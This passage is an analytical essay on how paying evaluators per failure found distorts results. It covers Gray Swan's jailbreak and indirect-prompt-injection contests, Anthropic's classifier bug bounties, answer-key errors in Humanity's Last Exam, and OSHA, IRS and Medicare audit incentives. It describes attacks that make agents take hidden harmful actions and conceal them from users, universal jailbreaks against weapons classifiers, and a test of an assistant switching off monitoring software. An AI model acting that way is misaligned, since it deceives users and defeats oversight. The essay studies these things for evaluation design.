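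The rules did prevent some of the distortions that a count can cause. The organisers chose the scenarios and the criteria for success, so nobody could raise their score with trivial failures of their own choosing. The leaderboards also counted only one break per person for each combination of model and scenario. Rewording a successful attack earned no more points against the same model in the same scenario, but the attacker could score again with another model or in another scenario.

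Some attacks could be reused with little change. The 2025 paper describes one template in which the attacker only had to swap in a different harmful request. It worked in 58% of scenarios on one Google model, 50% on another and 45% on a third, and in 33% on each of two models from other companies. Across 44 scenarios, that would come to about 96 breaks from this one template. A reader could mistake them for 96 separate weaknesses, though they are not necessarily padding. The paper reports that most attacks were highly tailored to one model and scenario, but it does not give the share of the 62,000 successes that reused a template.

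The judging probably raised the count too. AI judges ruled on each attack immediately, and participants who disagreed could appeal to human experts from the British and American institutes. Participants had reason to appeal when a judge wrongly rejected an attack, but not when it wrongly accepted one.

The researchers later selected 4,700 of the successes for a benchmark. They filtered the attacks with a stricter AI judge, then kept at most five for each combination of model and scenario. Most of the reduction came from this selection method. With 22 models and 44 scenarios, the benchmark could hold at most 4,840 attacks, so nearly every combination must have supplied its full five. On average, there were about 64 successes per combination to choose from. The contest produced far more examples than the benchmark needed, but the reduction doesn't show how many of the others were copies or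 would have failed the stricter judge.

### The follow-up contest

Gray Swan then ran a contest on indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something that an AI agent reads, such as an email. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Success was harder this time because, in most scenarios, the agent had to take a harmful action and conceal it in its reply to the user.

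| | 2025 contest | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Attacks kept for the benchmark | 4,700 | 2,679 |

Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact duplicates before counting, so an attack with one changed word remained a separate success. They noted that some participants may have made many attempts with a single strategy, but left these in the data because it was "unclear what is the right way of deduplicating for such cases".

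To find reused templates, they looked for groups of very similar attacks that had worked in at least three scenarios, and found five. The largest group contained 63 attacks, all from one person, which between them succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Three of the other groups also came from one person each. But the five groups contained only 117 attacks, equal to about 4% of the benchmark, so obvious copying across scenarios explains few of the successes. The real share of reused ideas is probably higher, because the search left out templates that people used in only one or two scenarios and copies they reworded heavily.

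The success rate for each model stayed roughly constant throughout the contest, so participants did not visibly run out of easy attacks. This may be partly because a small variation on an old attack still counted as new. An attack also had to work only once to count, and when the researchers repeated the benchmark attacks, many failed against the model they had originally broken.

Some breaks were much more informative than others. The benchmark included 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, and these worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, a weaker model, worked on Opus. Attempts succeeded 0.5% of the time on Opus and 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a break on Opus took about 17 times as many attempts. A contest that awards one point for any break therefore gives people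 little reason to target the most resistant model.

Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus and 19,600 on Gemini. The contest hid the models' names, but participants could see which models failed and switch freely between them. Some may therefore have shifted to the easier target, which would be a form of diversion, but two models are too few to establish this.

Paying for each failure found still makes sense if the client mainly wants many examples. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped analyse the contest and will receive data from it. CAISI said in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that the data would help it improve its own security tests.

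Neither contest can show how much the prize rules affected what participants did, because nobody ran the same contest under different rules. Gray Swan held a very small contest at DEF CON 33, a hacker conference, where judges awarded prizes for interesting attacks, but it was not a controlled comparison.

Gray Swan has had several chances to test how prize rules affect what contest participants find. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists six rounds of Gray Swan's indirect prompt injection contest between late 2025 and August 2026. In October 2026, Gray Swan's *Latest News* announced a $300,000 challenge with the largest prize pool yet. In a future round, Gray Swan could pay a randomly chosen half of the participants by the number of breaks they find and the other half by the severity of those breaks, while giving everyone the same models and scenarios.

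### Paying for one method that works everywhere

Anthropic, by contrast, offered its largest prizes for universal jailbreaks that worked on a whole set of harmful questions. The target was a Claude model protected by classifiers, which are separate AI models that screen requests and replies for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

*Constitutional Classifiers*, from 2025, describes the first programme. Anthropic invited 405 people through HackerOne, of whom about 183 actively took part, and gave them ten questions. Answers were scored against a list of details that a harmful answer would contain, and an answer counted if it scored at least half as high as one from a model with no safeguards. The red-teamers worked for an estimated 4,720 hours and submitted 113 reports. Nine reports answered more than six questions, but none answered all ten.

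Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report and scaled the payment to the number of questions answered, so red-teamers could earn money for partial success. It paid out $95,000 in total, including almost $3,000 for surveys about working hours. If Anthropic had paid only for all ten answers, no attack on the classifiers would have earned anything. Red-teamers with a method that worked on seven questions might have kept it to themselves, and others might have given up much sooner.

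Those partial results were useful because a method that reliably answers one dangerous question could matter a great deal to someone who lacks only that answer, even if the method isn't universal. More than 30 reports answered the easiest question, while only four answered the hardest. Anthropic focuses on universal methods because making such a weapon takes many steps, and a novice would need help with most of them. If an attacker had a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.6%. The argument is weaker for an expert who is stuck on a single step.

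One report revealed an unexpected problem of the kind that a narrow prize can leave unreported. It seemed at first to contain a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic traced the result to its own mistake in installing the safeguards. The classifiers had flagged the harmful replies, but the system had kept sending text for a short time afterwards. A developer can find some unreported problems in its logs, but only by searching an enormous number of queries.

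The 2025 paper concludes that the programme's red-teamers mainly exploited the scoring rather than the safeguards. In a form of padding, some reports scored well with very long answers that happened to include many of the expected details, though these answers would have been much less useful to an attacker than their scores suggested. The payment rule also worked like a quota, because red-teamers earned nothing more for improving an answer past the halfway mark.

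The 2026 follow-up, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested four versions of the safeguards with eight questions and top prizes of $25,000 to $35,000. It classed an attack as high-risk if the attack drew answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| Safeguards | Red-teaming queries | High-risk attacks | High-risk attacks per million queries |
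|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| Replies screened together with requests | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| Cheaper two-stage screening | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 |

Four attacks on the older design and one on the second version got answers to all eight questions at the half-detail level. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version without finding one that did.

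The final version's low rate is based on a single attack, which is very little evidence. If the final version had been no stronger than the older design, 198,000 queries would have produced about 3.7 high-risk attacks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none.

Anthropic also changed the prizes for the last two versions, paying more for universal attacks and less for attacks that answered fewer questions. It also raised the reward by 5% for each answer that reached three-quarters of an unguarded model's detail, which gave people a reason to continue past the halfway mark. But the lower rewards for partial attacks may have led people to find or report fewer of them, which would make the newer safeguards look stronger in the table than they were.

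An unclaimed prize is weak evidence that a model is safe. Nobody in the bounty programme found an attack that made the third version answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would. But expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in 2025. It tests knowledge and reasoning rather than safety, but contributors could submit a question for review only if leading models had failed it. The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes for the best questions.

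In July 2025, FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI systems for scientific research, published an audit of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. It found that published research directly contradicted 29% of the answers (±3.7 percentage points). FutureHouse blamed the incentive to write questions that models could not answer, and noted that reviewers did not have to verify an answer fully if doing so would take more than five minutes. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. The official answer was oganesson, a synthetic element of which scientists have made only a few atoms. FutureHouse objected that oganesson is probably a solid rather than a gas, and probably too reactive to count as noble.

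The exam's team did its own review and reached a lower estimate. Its experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers in a sample from biology, chemistry and health, and about 15% across the public exam. The team replied that experts often disagree about material this difficult and that other expert-level tests have similar rates. It also announced a version of the exam that it would keep revising. The two estimates measure different things, since a published paper can be wrong and two reviewers can disagree without either being clearly mistaken. But if 18% of the answers were wrong, even a perfect model would score only about 82%.

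Physicists later found similar problems. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 closely reviewed physics questions from the exam had answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes an audit of 202 of the exam's physics questions. In 98 cases, the original grading had rejected the model's answer. The audit found the question or its answer key at fault in 86 of those cases, the grader in four and the model in eight. The model would have scored 51% under the original grading, and 93% with the 86 faulty questions removed and the four grading mistakes corrected.

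The same audit found errors in 30 of the 50 questions in another expert-written physics test, so the problem is not confined to Humanity's Last Exam.

### How a wrong answer key becomes a model failure

If the answer key is wrong, the grader marks a correct answer as a failure. A rule that admits only failed questions therefore keeps nearly every question with a wrong key and discards most of the sound questions that a good model can answer.

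Suppose contributors write 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong answer keys, and the model's answers never match those wrong keys.

| Sound questions the model answers correctly | Sound questions admitted | Questions with wrong keys admitted | Share of the test with wrong keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 10% |
| 90% | 95 | 50 | 34% |
| 98% | 19 | 50 | 72% |

In every row, contributors make errors in 5% of their questions. The share of errors in the finished test rises because the model improves. FutureHouse may therefore have put too much blame on the contributors' incentive, since the entry rule could produce a high error rate even if nobody wrote a misleading question to win a prize. The prize money could still have raised the error rate by rewarding ambiguous questions. In the randomised question-writing trial described earlier, paying people to fool a model changed what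 they asked.

The same arithmetic applies to safety evaluators. Suppose an evaluator's judging system mistakes a small, constant share of harmless answers for harmful ones. As the model becomes safer, real failures become rarer but false alarms do not. An honest evaluator who must report 20 failures would then report more false ones, unless someone checked each finding.

### How Humanity's First Exam checked its questions

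In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) also selected questions that models had failed, but they chose ones that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept a new question only if at least one of five leading models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They also wanted the failure to look absurd for such a capable model, a criterion they called "shock value". A mistake can be absurd without being harmful, so shock value does not measure severity.

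They wrote four variants of each question and checked the resulting sets in stages:

| Stage | Sets remaining |
|---|---|
| At least one model failed the original question and each of its variants | 315 |
| At least three of four people solved the original question | 251 |
| A further review found no serious fault in the set | 136 |

The further review removed 115 of 251 sets (46%), even though people had already solved the original questions. Some of these sets had a wrong answer or ambiguous wording, and others had unfaithful variants or automatic grading problems, so 46% is not an estimate of how many answer keys were wrong. Still, having people solve the questions was not enough to vet the sets. In that earlier stage, a reviewer had blamed the question or its key for only four of 248 wrong human answers.

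The checks seem to have worked. Kelly and colleagues gave the final test to 18 models and had Claude Fable 5.2 examine the answers marked wrong. It judged that only 3% might be right. That figure is approximate, because Claude Fable 5.2 was one of the models tested and people only spot-checked its work. The questions were also far easier to verify than those in Humanity's Last Exam, since people typically solved them in a minute or two.

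Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions, so the researchers had not selected the questions for those models' mistakes, which makes the results more informative. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. They answered all four questions correctly four times each in about 86% of sets. As with any test that admits only failures, these figures can't show how often models fail at easy tasks in general.

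Kelly and colleagues lost more than half of their sets to careful checking. If a contract had required 250 sets, the 251 that remained after the second stage would have met the target, but the 136 that remained after the final review would not have.

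## What happened when auditors and inspectors were judged by counts

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US agency that inspects workplaces, has admitted that counting inspections encouraged its staff to do less demanding ones. It has since tried three ways of giving more credit for difficult inspections, but there is little evidence that inspectors found more serious hazards as a result. In 1998, Congress barred OSHA and the tax agency from giving staff targets for enforcement results, such as citations or property seizures. But paying for results has sometimes worked. Auditors who kept a share of the money they recovered for Medicare, the US health programme for older and disabled people, saved the government far more than they cost.

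### How OSHA counted inspections

OSHA counted inspections rather than violations. Since 1998, *Public Law 105-198* (U.S. Congress, 1998) has forbidden the agency to evaluate inspectors by results such as the number of citations they issue, or to set quotas or goals for those results. A count of inspections measures effort, but it can still distort the work, because an oil refinery and a trench on a building site each count as one inspection even though the refinery takes far longer.

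In October 2015, OSHA announced that it had never set quotas even for inspections, according to ISHN's *OSHA to change the way it plans inspections*. But Safety News Alert's *Fewer OSHA inspections but more impact* reported that local offices had always had goals for the number of inspections, and EHS Today's *NSC 2015* (2015) reported that the agency used the number, typically about 40,000 a year, as a target. Both accounts can be true, because an office can have a goal without giving any inspector a personal quota. The goal still gives the office's manager a reason to send inspectors to the trench.

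According to Naylor Network, David Michaels, who ran OSHA at the time, wrote in a 2015 memo that the count penalised managers who took on complex inspections. The agency repeated the point under the next administration, when Kapust (2019) wrote in *Revisions to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) Weighting System* that the count had "created an unintended incentive to complete less demanding inspections". An agency has little reason to invent a fault in its own management, so the admission is good evidence that work shifted to less demanding inspections, but it includes no figures to show how much.

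### Weighted units

In October 2015, the start of fiscal year 2016, OSHA began measuring its work in "enforcement units". A routine inspection earned one unit, and a process safety management inspection, which covers a plant that handles dangerous chemicals, earned seven. A group of national and field staff had worked out how long each kind of inspection took, and OSHA had tested the system alongside the old count for two years.

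The units came from a formula that OSHA later published:

units = ½ × (average days for this kind of inspection / average days for all inspections + average hours for this kind / average hours for all)

The average inspection took 36 days from start to finish and 27.8 hours of work. A type of inspection that typically took three times as many days (108) and five times as many hours (139) would therefore earn (3 + 5)/2, or four units. The aim was to give an office about the same credit for a month spent on one refinery as for a month spent on several building sites. According to National Law Review, Michaels said this would let staff take on complicated inspections without worrying about their goals.

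The table shows how many inspections OSHA carried out before and after the change. It leaves out 2020 and 2021, when the pandemic sharply reduced inspections.

| Fiscal year | Measure in use | All inspections | Planned by OSHA | Prompted by complaints, injuries or referrals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Count | 40,961 | 23,078 | 17,883 |
| 2014 | Count | 36,163 | 19,222 | 16,941 |
| 2015 | Count | 35,820 | 16,527 | 19,293 |
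| 2016 | Weighted units | 31,948 | 12,731 | 19,217 |
| 2018 | Weighted units | 32,023 | 13,956 | 18,067 |
| 2019 | Weighted units | 33,393 | 14,900 | 18,493 |
| 2022 | Revised units | 31,820 | 14,081 | 17,739 |
| 2024 | Revised units | 34,625 | 17,170 | 17,455 |
| 2025 | New index | 30,273 | 13,962 | 16,311 |

Inspections fell by 11% in the first year of weighting. Nearly all of the drop (3,796 of 3,872) was in inspections that OSHA planned itself, where an office has the most freedom to replace several short inspections with a long one. The new incentive could be expected to cause this, but planned inspections had already been falling for years under the plain count. The number of OSHA inspectors also fell, from 1,106 in 2010 to 952 in 2016, according to *Workplace Safety & Health Enforcement Falls to Lowest Levels in Decades* (2019), a brief from the workers' advocacy group NELP. From January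 2015, employers also had to report every amputation and hospitalisation, which created new work for OSHA.

#### Did inspectors take on harder cases?

If the weights worked, complex inspections should have become more common, or at least held steady. These are the numbers for six kinds of inspection that earned extra units. The 2016 and 2018 figures come from NELP, and the 2017 and 2019 figures come from OSHA's summaries.

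| Kind of inspection | Units each | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant cases, with high penalties | 8 | 131 | 67 | 66 | 106 |
| Ergonomics, such as repetitive strain | 5 | 69 | 47 | 23 | 31 |
| Heat | 4 | 187 | 106 | 105 | 197 |
| Deaths and catastrophes | 3 | 866 | 812 | 906 | 880 |
| Measuring workers' exposure to chemicals or noise | 2 | 1,582 | 1,501 | 1,285 | 1,192 |
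| Combustible dust | 2 | 491 | 422 | 396 | 373 |

Most types of OSHA inspection that earned extra units declined after the first year, although the weights stayed the same. Inspections of deaths held steady, but OSHA has to investigate those regardless of how many units they earn. The share of all inspections that earned extra units fell from 13.8% in 2016 to 11.8% in 2018.

A new administration with different priorities took office in January 2017, and the number of inspectors had fallen to 870 by March 2019. The weights may have helped, but these changes may have outweighed their effect. A 2015 breakdown of the same categories would be more useful because it would show whether complex inspections jumped when the weights took effect. OSHA should have those figures from its two-year trial.

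There is little evidence that inspectors found more serious hazards. Naylor Network's *OSHA Inspections Fall to 20-Year Low in Fiscal 2016* reported that 74% of inspections in 2016 found at least one violation, up from 69% in 2015, so offices may have chosen their targets slightly better. But a violation can be trivial, and the total number of violations fell by 9%, to 58,549, leaving the average at about 1.8 per inspection, the same as in 2015.

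Having two measures also let people choose the one that suited them. In the first year of the Trump administration, inspections rose by about 1% while units fell from 42,900 to 41,829, according to the Washington Examiner's *OSHA inspections up under Trump, but less intense*. Safety+Health's *OSHA enforcement trending downward, advocacy group claims; DOL says inspection totals up* reports that NELP then argued from the units and the Labor Department from the inspections. Units recovered to 42,929 in 2019, and NELP's brief that December led with the raw number of inspections, which was still well below its level under earlier administrations.

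### The 2020 revision and the 2025 index

The first weights rewarded inspections mainly for taking a long time. Kapust wrote that time was not the only major factor in an inspection's impact. For fiscal 2020, OSHA multiplied the time-based weights by numbers that reflected its priorities. The last column below divides the new units by the work involved.

| Kind of inspection | Old units | New units | Work, relative to an average inspection | New units per unit of work |
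|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant cases | 8 | 7 | 5.5 | 1.3 |
| Deaths; process safety | 3; 7 | 5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Planned inspections for falls, electrocution, trench collapses and moving objects | 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 6 |
| Heat; ergonomics; workplace violence | 4; 5; 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Most others | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An office that wanted more units now had a strong reason to look for fall hazards. With the work needed for one heat inspection, worth two units, it could do three fall inspections, worth nine in total. NELP objected that the change again rewarded quick inspections and inflated the totals. The new weights did inflate the totals. When OSHA applied them to its 2016 inspections, the total for the same inspections rose from 40,199 units to 60,054. The agency acknowledged that old and new units were not comparable.

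The first complaint is harder to judge. OSHA chose falls, electrocution and the rest because they are the leading causes of death in construction, so an hour spent inspecting scaffolding may well save more lives than an hour spent on repetitive strain. Easy inspections are only a problem if they do less good per hour than the ones they replace. But a list of common causes of death isn't enough to justify a sixfold weight. The weight should depend on how many deaths an extra inspection prevents, and OSHA gives no such estimate in its explanation of the weights.

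OSHA said that it gave units for completed inspections, not for citations, but its coding rules make that distinction less clear. When it sorted past inspections into the new categories, it identified many of the heat, ergonomics and violence inspections by a citation or a warning letter to the employer. Under such a rule, an inspector who spent weeks on a suspected heat hazard and found nothing would usually earn only one unit. Units for "significant cases" also depend on what the inspector finds, because those cases require high penalties.

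In fiscal 2025, the agency replaced the units with an Enforcement Impact Index. OSHA says the index gives weight to inspections that use a lot of resources, target hazards in the agency's special programmes or serve its priority goals. OSHA also calculated the index for earlier years. It rose by 16% between 2022 and 2024, while inspections rose by 9%. Offices were still working under the old weights then, so the rise does not show how the index affects them, but it provides a baseline.

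The first year under the index does not look like a success, though the index may not be the reason. OSHA carried out 13% fewer inspections in 2025 than in 2024, and 19% fewer of the kind it plans itself. *Apparent Downward Trend in OSHA Enforcement* (Deffebach, Kapoor and Keller, 2026) describes a letter from six Democratic senators that cited internal figures for April to September 2025. In those figures, citations for wilful violations, the most serious category, were down 42% from a year earlier, and inspections were down 20%. The letter's inspection totals are too high to match OSHA's published ones, so they may include other work.

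### The ban on enforcement quotas at the tax agency

In September 1997, taxpayers and Internal Revenue Service (IRS) staff told a Senate committee about abusive tax collection and pressure to produce results such as property seizures. Congress responded in July 1998 with an act that reorganised the agency. Section 1204 of the act bars managers from using "records of tax enforcement results" to evaluate enforcement staff or to set or suggest quotas. TIGTA's *Fiscal Year 2025 Statutory Audit of Compliance With Legal Guidelines* (2025), from the inspector general who oversees the IRS, explains that the purpose was to make staff decide each case on its facts rather than to meet a statistical goal.

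The ban covers the amount of tax an employee collects, the number of seizures, and the number of suspected frauds the employee refers to investigators. A manager may still examine an individual case and judge whether the employee handled it well. This takes more time and expertise than counting, but it lets the manager give full credit for a difficult case that ended without a seizure.

After the act, seizures fell from about 10,000 in fiscal 1997 to fewer than 200 in 1999. Some of the earlier seizures were presumably abusive, but it is hard to believe that 98% were. The act also required new legal steps before a seizure and made certain kinds of misconduct grounds for dismissal, which frightened many employees, so the drop can't be attributed to the ban on quotas alone. Still, it shows that an agency can overcorrect when it tries to stop employees from chasing numbers.

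TIGTA has to check compliance every year. For the audit it published in September 2025, it used software to search 3,598 performance evaluations for risky phrases, such as a number followed by "seizure". The search found 766 phrases in 441 documents. Auditors read them all and found no violations, compared with 12, 13 and 7 in the three previous fiscal years.

The clean result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the evaluations came from three units with about a tenth of the 37,000 employees the ban covers. None came from the division for small businesses and the self-employed, which has half of those employees. A search of written evaluations would also miss targets that managers mention only in conversation, just as a search of contracts would miss an unwritten target for an AI red team.

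IRS managers must certify every quarter that they have not used enforcement results improperly. In fiscal 2024, 874 of their responses indicated a possible violation, but only six had a matching report. The IRS said most of the other managers had misunderstood the questions. If so, the certifications were of little use as a check. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration recommended rewriting them.

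### Finding targets in internal audit

Internal auditors check their own company's work, and the company can set them a target. *Internal Audit Results* (Munro, 2025) describes a client that expected its internal auditors to find at least twice as many problems as the external auditor who certifies it. This is the closest known example of a failure quota outside AI, because it sets a minimum number of findings rather than of inspections.

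Unlike a fixed number, a target tied to the external auditor's count falls when the company improves. If the external auditor finds five problems instead of ten, the internal team has to find ten rather than 20. But the target also falls if the external auditor is lazy. And it doesn't account for severity, so the internal team could meet it with 20 missing signatures when the external auditor found ten unguarded machines.

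Munro noticed something like diversion at this client and one other. Both held certificates for environmental or safety management as well as quality, but their internal auditors seemed to concentrate on quality. The target may have contributed, since people find problems fastest in the field they know. Munro instead blames narrow checklists and auditors uncomfortable asking questions outside their specialism. The client may also have set the target because its auditors were finding too little. Munro's observations cover only two companies and include no figures, so they can't show which explanation is right.

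Munro's remedies deal with where auditors look, and include comparing internal findings with the external auditor's, topic by topic, to reveal gaps. A developer could do the same with its own red team and an outside evaluator. If the evaluator found failures in long autonomous tasks and the red team had found none, the developer would learn more from that gap than from either group's total count of failures.

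Guidance from the Institute of Internal Auditors (2025) lists dozens of possible performance measures, but the total number of findings is not among them. Several measures do involve findings, such as the number that come from audits linked to the organisation's strategy, the number that repeat earlier findings, and the number that managers disagree with. Others track coverage, such as the share of audits that deal with high-risk parts of the organisation, which has the largest weight (40%) in one sample scorecard.

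The guidance also warns that its own measures can backfire. If a company judges auditors by how many of their recommendations managers carry out, the auditors may make easier recommendations instead of difficult but necessary ones. If it counts disagreements, managers may come to see findings as negotiable. The number of audits per person doesn't account for some audits being much more complex than others, which was OSHA's original problem. The Chartered Institute of Internal Auditors in Britain adds that faster audits may be worse ones, and that this may go unnoticed for many months.

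These warnings draw on professional experience rather than experiments. They are still relevant to AI developers, who may think they can avoid the faults of a count by rewarding evaluators only for failures that get fixed. That would give evaluators a reason to report failures that are easy to fix. A model's tendency to deceive users could be far more dangerous than its giving a wrong drug dose, but the developer might need a year to train out the deception.

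### Medicare auditors who kept a share

Medicare has paid private contractors a contingency fee to find claims it should not have paid. It tried this in a few states from 2005 to 2008 and extended it nationwide by 2010. Contractors reviewed claims from hospitals and doctors and earned roughly 9% to 12.5% of the amounts they corrected. They also earned a fee for finding underpayments. If a hospital won an appeal, the contractor had to return its fee.

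The contractors concentrated on hospital admissions, especially short ones. They often accepted that a patient had needed treatment but argued that the hospital should have provided it as outpatient care, which costs Medicare less. The fee explains this choice, because at 10% a contractor would earn $600 by overturning a $6,000 hospital stay and $10 by overturning a $100 visit to a doctor. A flat payment per error would have made the $100 visit just as attractive.

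In 2010, the health department's inspector general reported that the contractors had referred only two cases of possible fraud during the three-year trial. The inspector general pointed out that contractors received no fee for a case that turned out to be fraud, which might have discouraged them from referring such cases. A contractor who noticed something suspicious would have earned more by treating it as a mistake. The number of frauds they could have found is unknown, so the few referrals suggest but do not prove that the fees drew contractors away from fraud.

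Hospitals complained that the contractors rejected valid claims to earn fees. The inspector general reported in 2013 that providers had appealed about 6% of the overpayments found in fiscal 2010 and 2011, and had won about 44% of those appeals. Contractors therefore lost their fees on fewer than 3% of their findings, which gave them little reason to avoid doubtful ones. The share of findings that were wrong could have been much higher than 3%, because appeals take time and money, or much lower than 44%, because hospitals presumably appealed their strongest cases.

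The appeals also contributed to a backlog so large that in 2014 Medicare offered hospitals 68% of the disputed amount to drop their appeals over short stays. By then it had stopped most audits of short stays while it introduced a clearer rule on when to admit a patient.

The best study of the programme nevertheless found that it worked. *Monitoring for Waste* (Shi, 2024) compared similar hospitals on either side of a boundary between a more and a less aggressive contractor. Every dollar Medicare spent on the audits saved it $24 to $29. Most of the saving came from hospitals making fewer unnecessary admissions, and a minority from money the contractors reclaimed. Shi found no evidence that patients' health suffered, but hospitals had to spend more on administration, including software to judge whether an admission was necessary.

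Anyone who judged the programme by the money recovered would therefore have missed most of its benefit. There was also less to recover as hospitals changed their behaviour, so a buyer who relied only on the contractors' results could have mistaken the audits' success for a loss of value.

### Police quotas

Police forces have used quotas for tickets and arrests, usually unofficially, and several American states now ban them. In 2017, New York City agreed to pay up to $75 million to settle a lawsuit over about 900,000 summonses that courts had dismissed as legally insufficient. The plaintiffs said that officers trying to meet quotas had issued them without good grounds, which would mean the officers had padded their counts. The city denied that it had quotas, and the settlement did not resolve whether it did.

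A natural experiment in the same city suggests that the activity officers were counting did little to prevent serious crime. During a dispute with the mayor, officers sharply reduced summonses and arrests for minor offences for several weeks from December 2014. *Evidence that curtailing proactive policing can reduce major crime* (Sullivan and O'Keeffe, 2017) found that complaints of major crime fell by 3% to 6% during the slowdown. They should have risen if enforcement against minor offences prevented much serious crime. However, complaints may have fallen for some other reason, and the study did not test a change in quotas.

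### How far this applies to AI evaluation

OSHA had much the same problem with refineries as the evaluator in the opening example, who dropped a 60-hour server test because the contract required 15 findings. Weighted units would remove that conflict. Suppose the contract instead required 15 units of completed tests, with one unit for every six hours that a test normally takes. The evaluator could earn ten units from the server test and the other five from five easy tests, using 90 of the 100 hours.

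The buyer would have to award the units whether or not the test revealed a failure. If the server test earned its ten units only when the assistant switched off the monitoring software, and the chance of that was one in three, the test would earn about 3.3 units on average. Easy tests would earn ten in the same time, so the evaluator would drop the server test again. But if completed tests always earned units, an evaluator could run the server test carelessly and still collect them. The buyer would need someone who could read the logs and judge the work, much as an IRS manager reviews a case.

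The comparison with AI evaluators is weaker when nobody has defined the failure. OSHA inspectors, tax examiners and Medicare auditors mostly apply written rules, so a second person can check the same workplace or claim against the same standard. AI evaluators often search for behaviour that no rule describes. A list of weights for different kinds of test can cover only the kinds someone has thought of, and the more credit it gives those, the less reason evaluators have to try something new.

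OSHA does a small amount of similar, less defined work. Where no specific rule applies, inspectors can rely on employers' general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards, and they use it for heat, ergonomics, violence and some chemicals. Inspections that led to a general-duty citation or warning letter dropped 40%, from 345 in 2016 to 207 in 2018, while inspections under OSHA's established programmes for falls and similar hazards rose 12%. The general-duty inspections earned three to five units each at the time and the others mostly one, so extra credit was not enough to protect the less defined work. Part of the drop may have occurred because new leaders were less willing to cite employers without a specific rule.

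Inspectors' employers can also check whether the work helped. NELP cites research that found injury rates fell for several years at workplaces OSHA had inspected, and Shi could measure how much Medicare saved. Buyers can't check most AI evaluations this way, because severe AI failures are too rare and too easy to overlook. Counting findings is therefore more tempting in AI evaluation than in workplace safety, and a misleading count is harder to correct.

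The consequences of excessive zeal differ too. An IRS employee chasing a quota can seize someone's home, which is why Congress was willing to give up some enforcement to prevent it. An AI evaluator with a quota can waste a developer's time and exaggerate a model's faults, but cannot punish anyone. Evaluators who depend on developers for fees or access, as the auditors in Gujarat depended on the plants they checked, are more likely to report too little than too much, and an IRS-style ban on quotas would not fix that.
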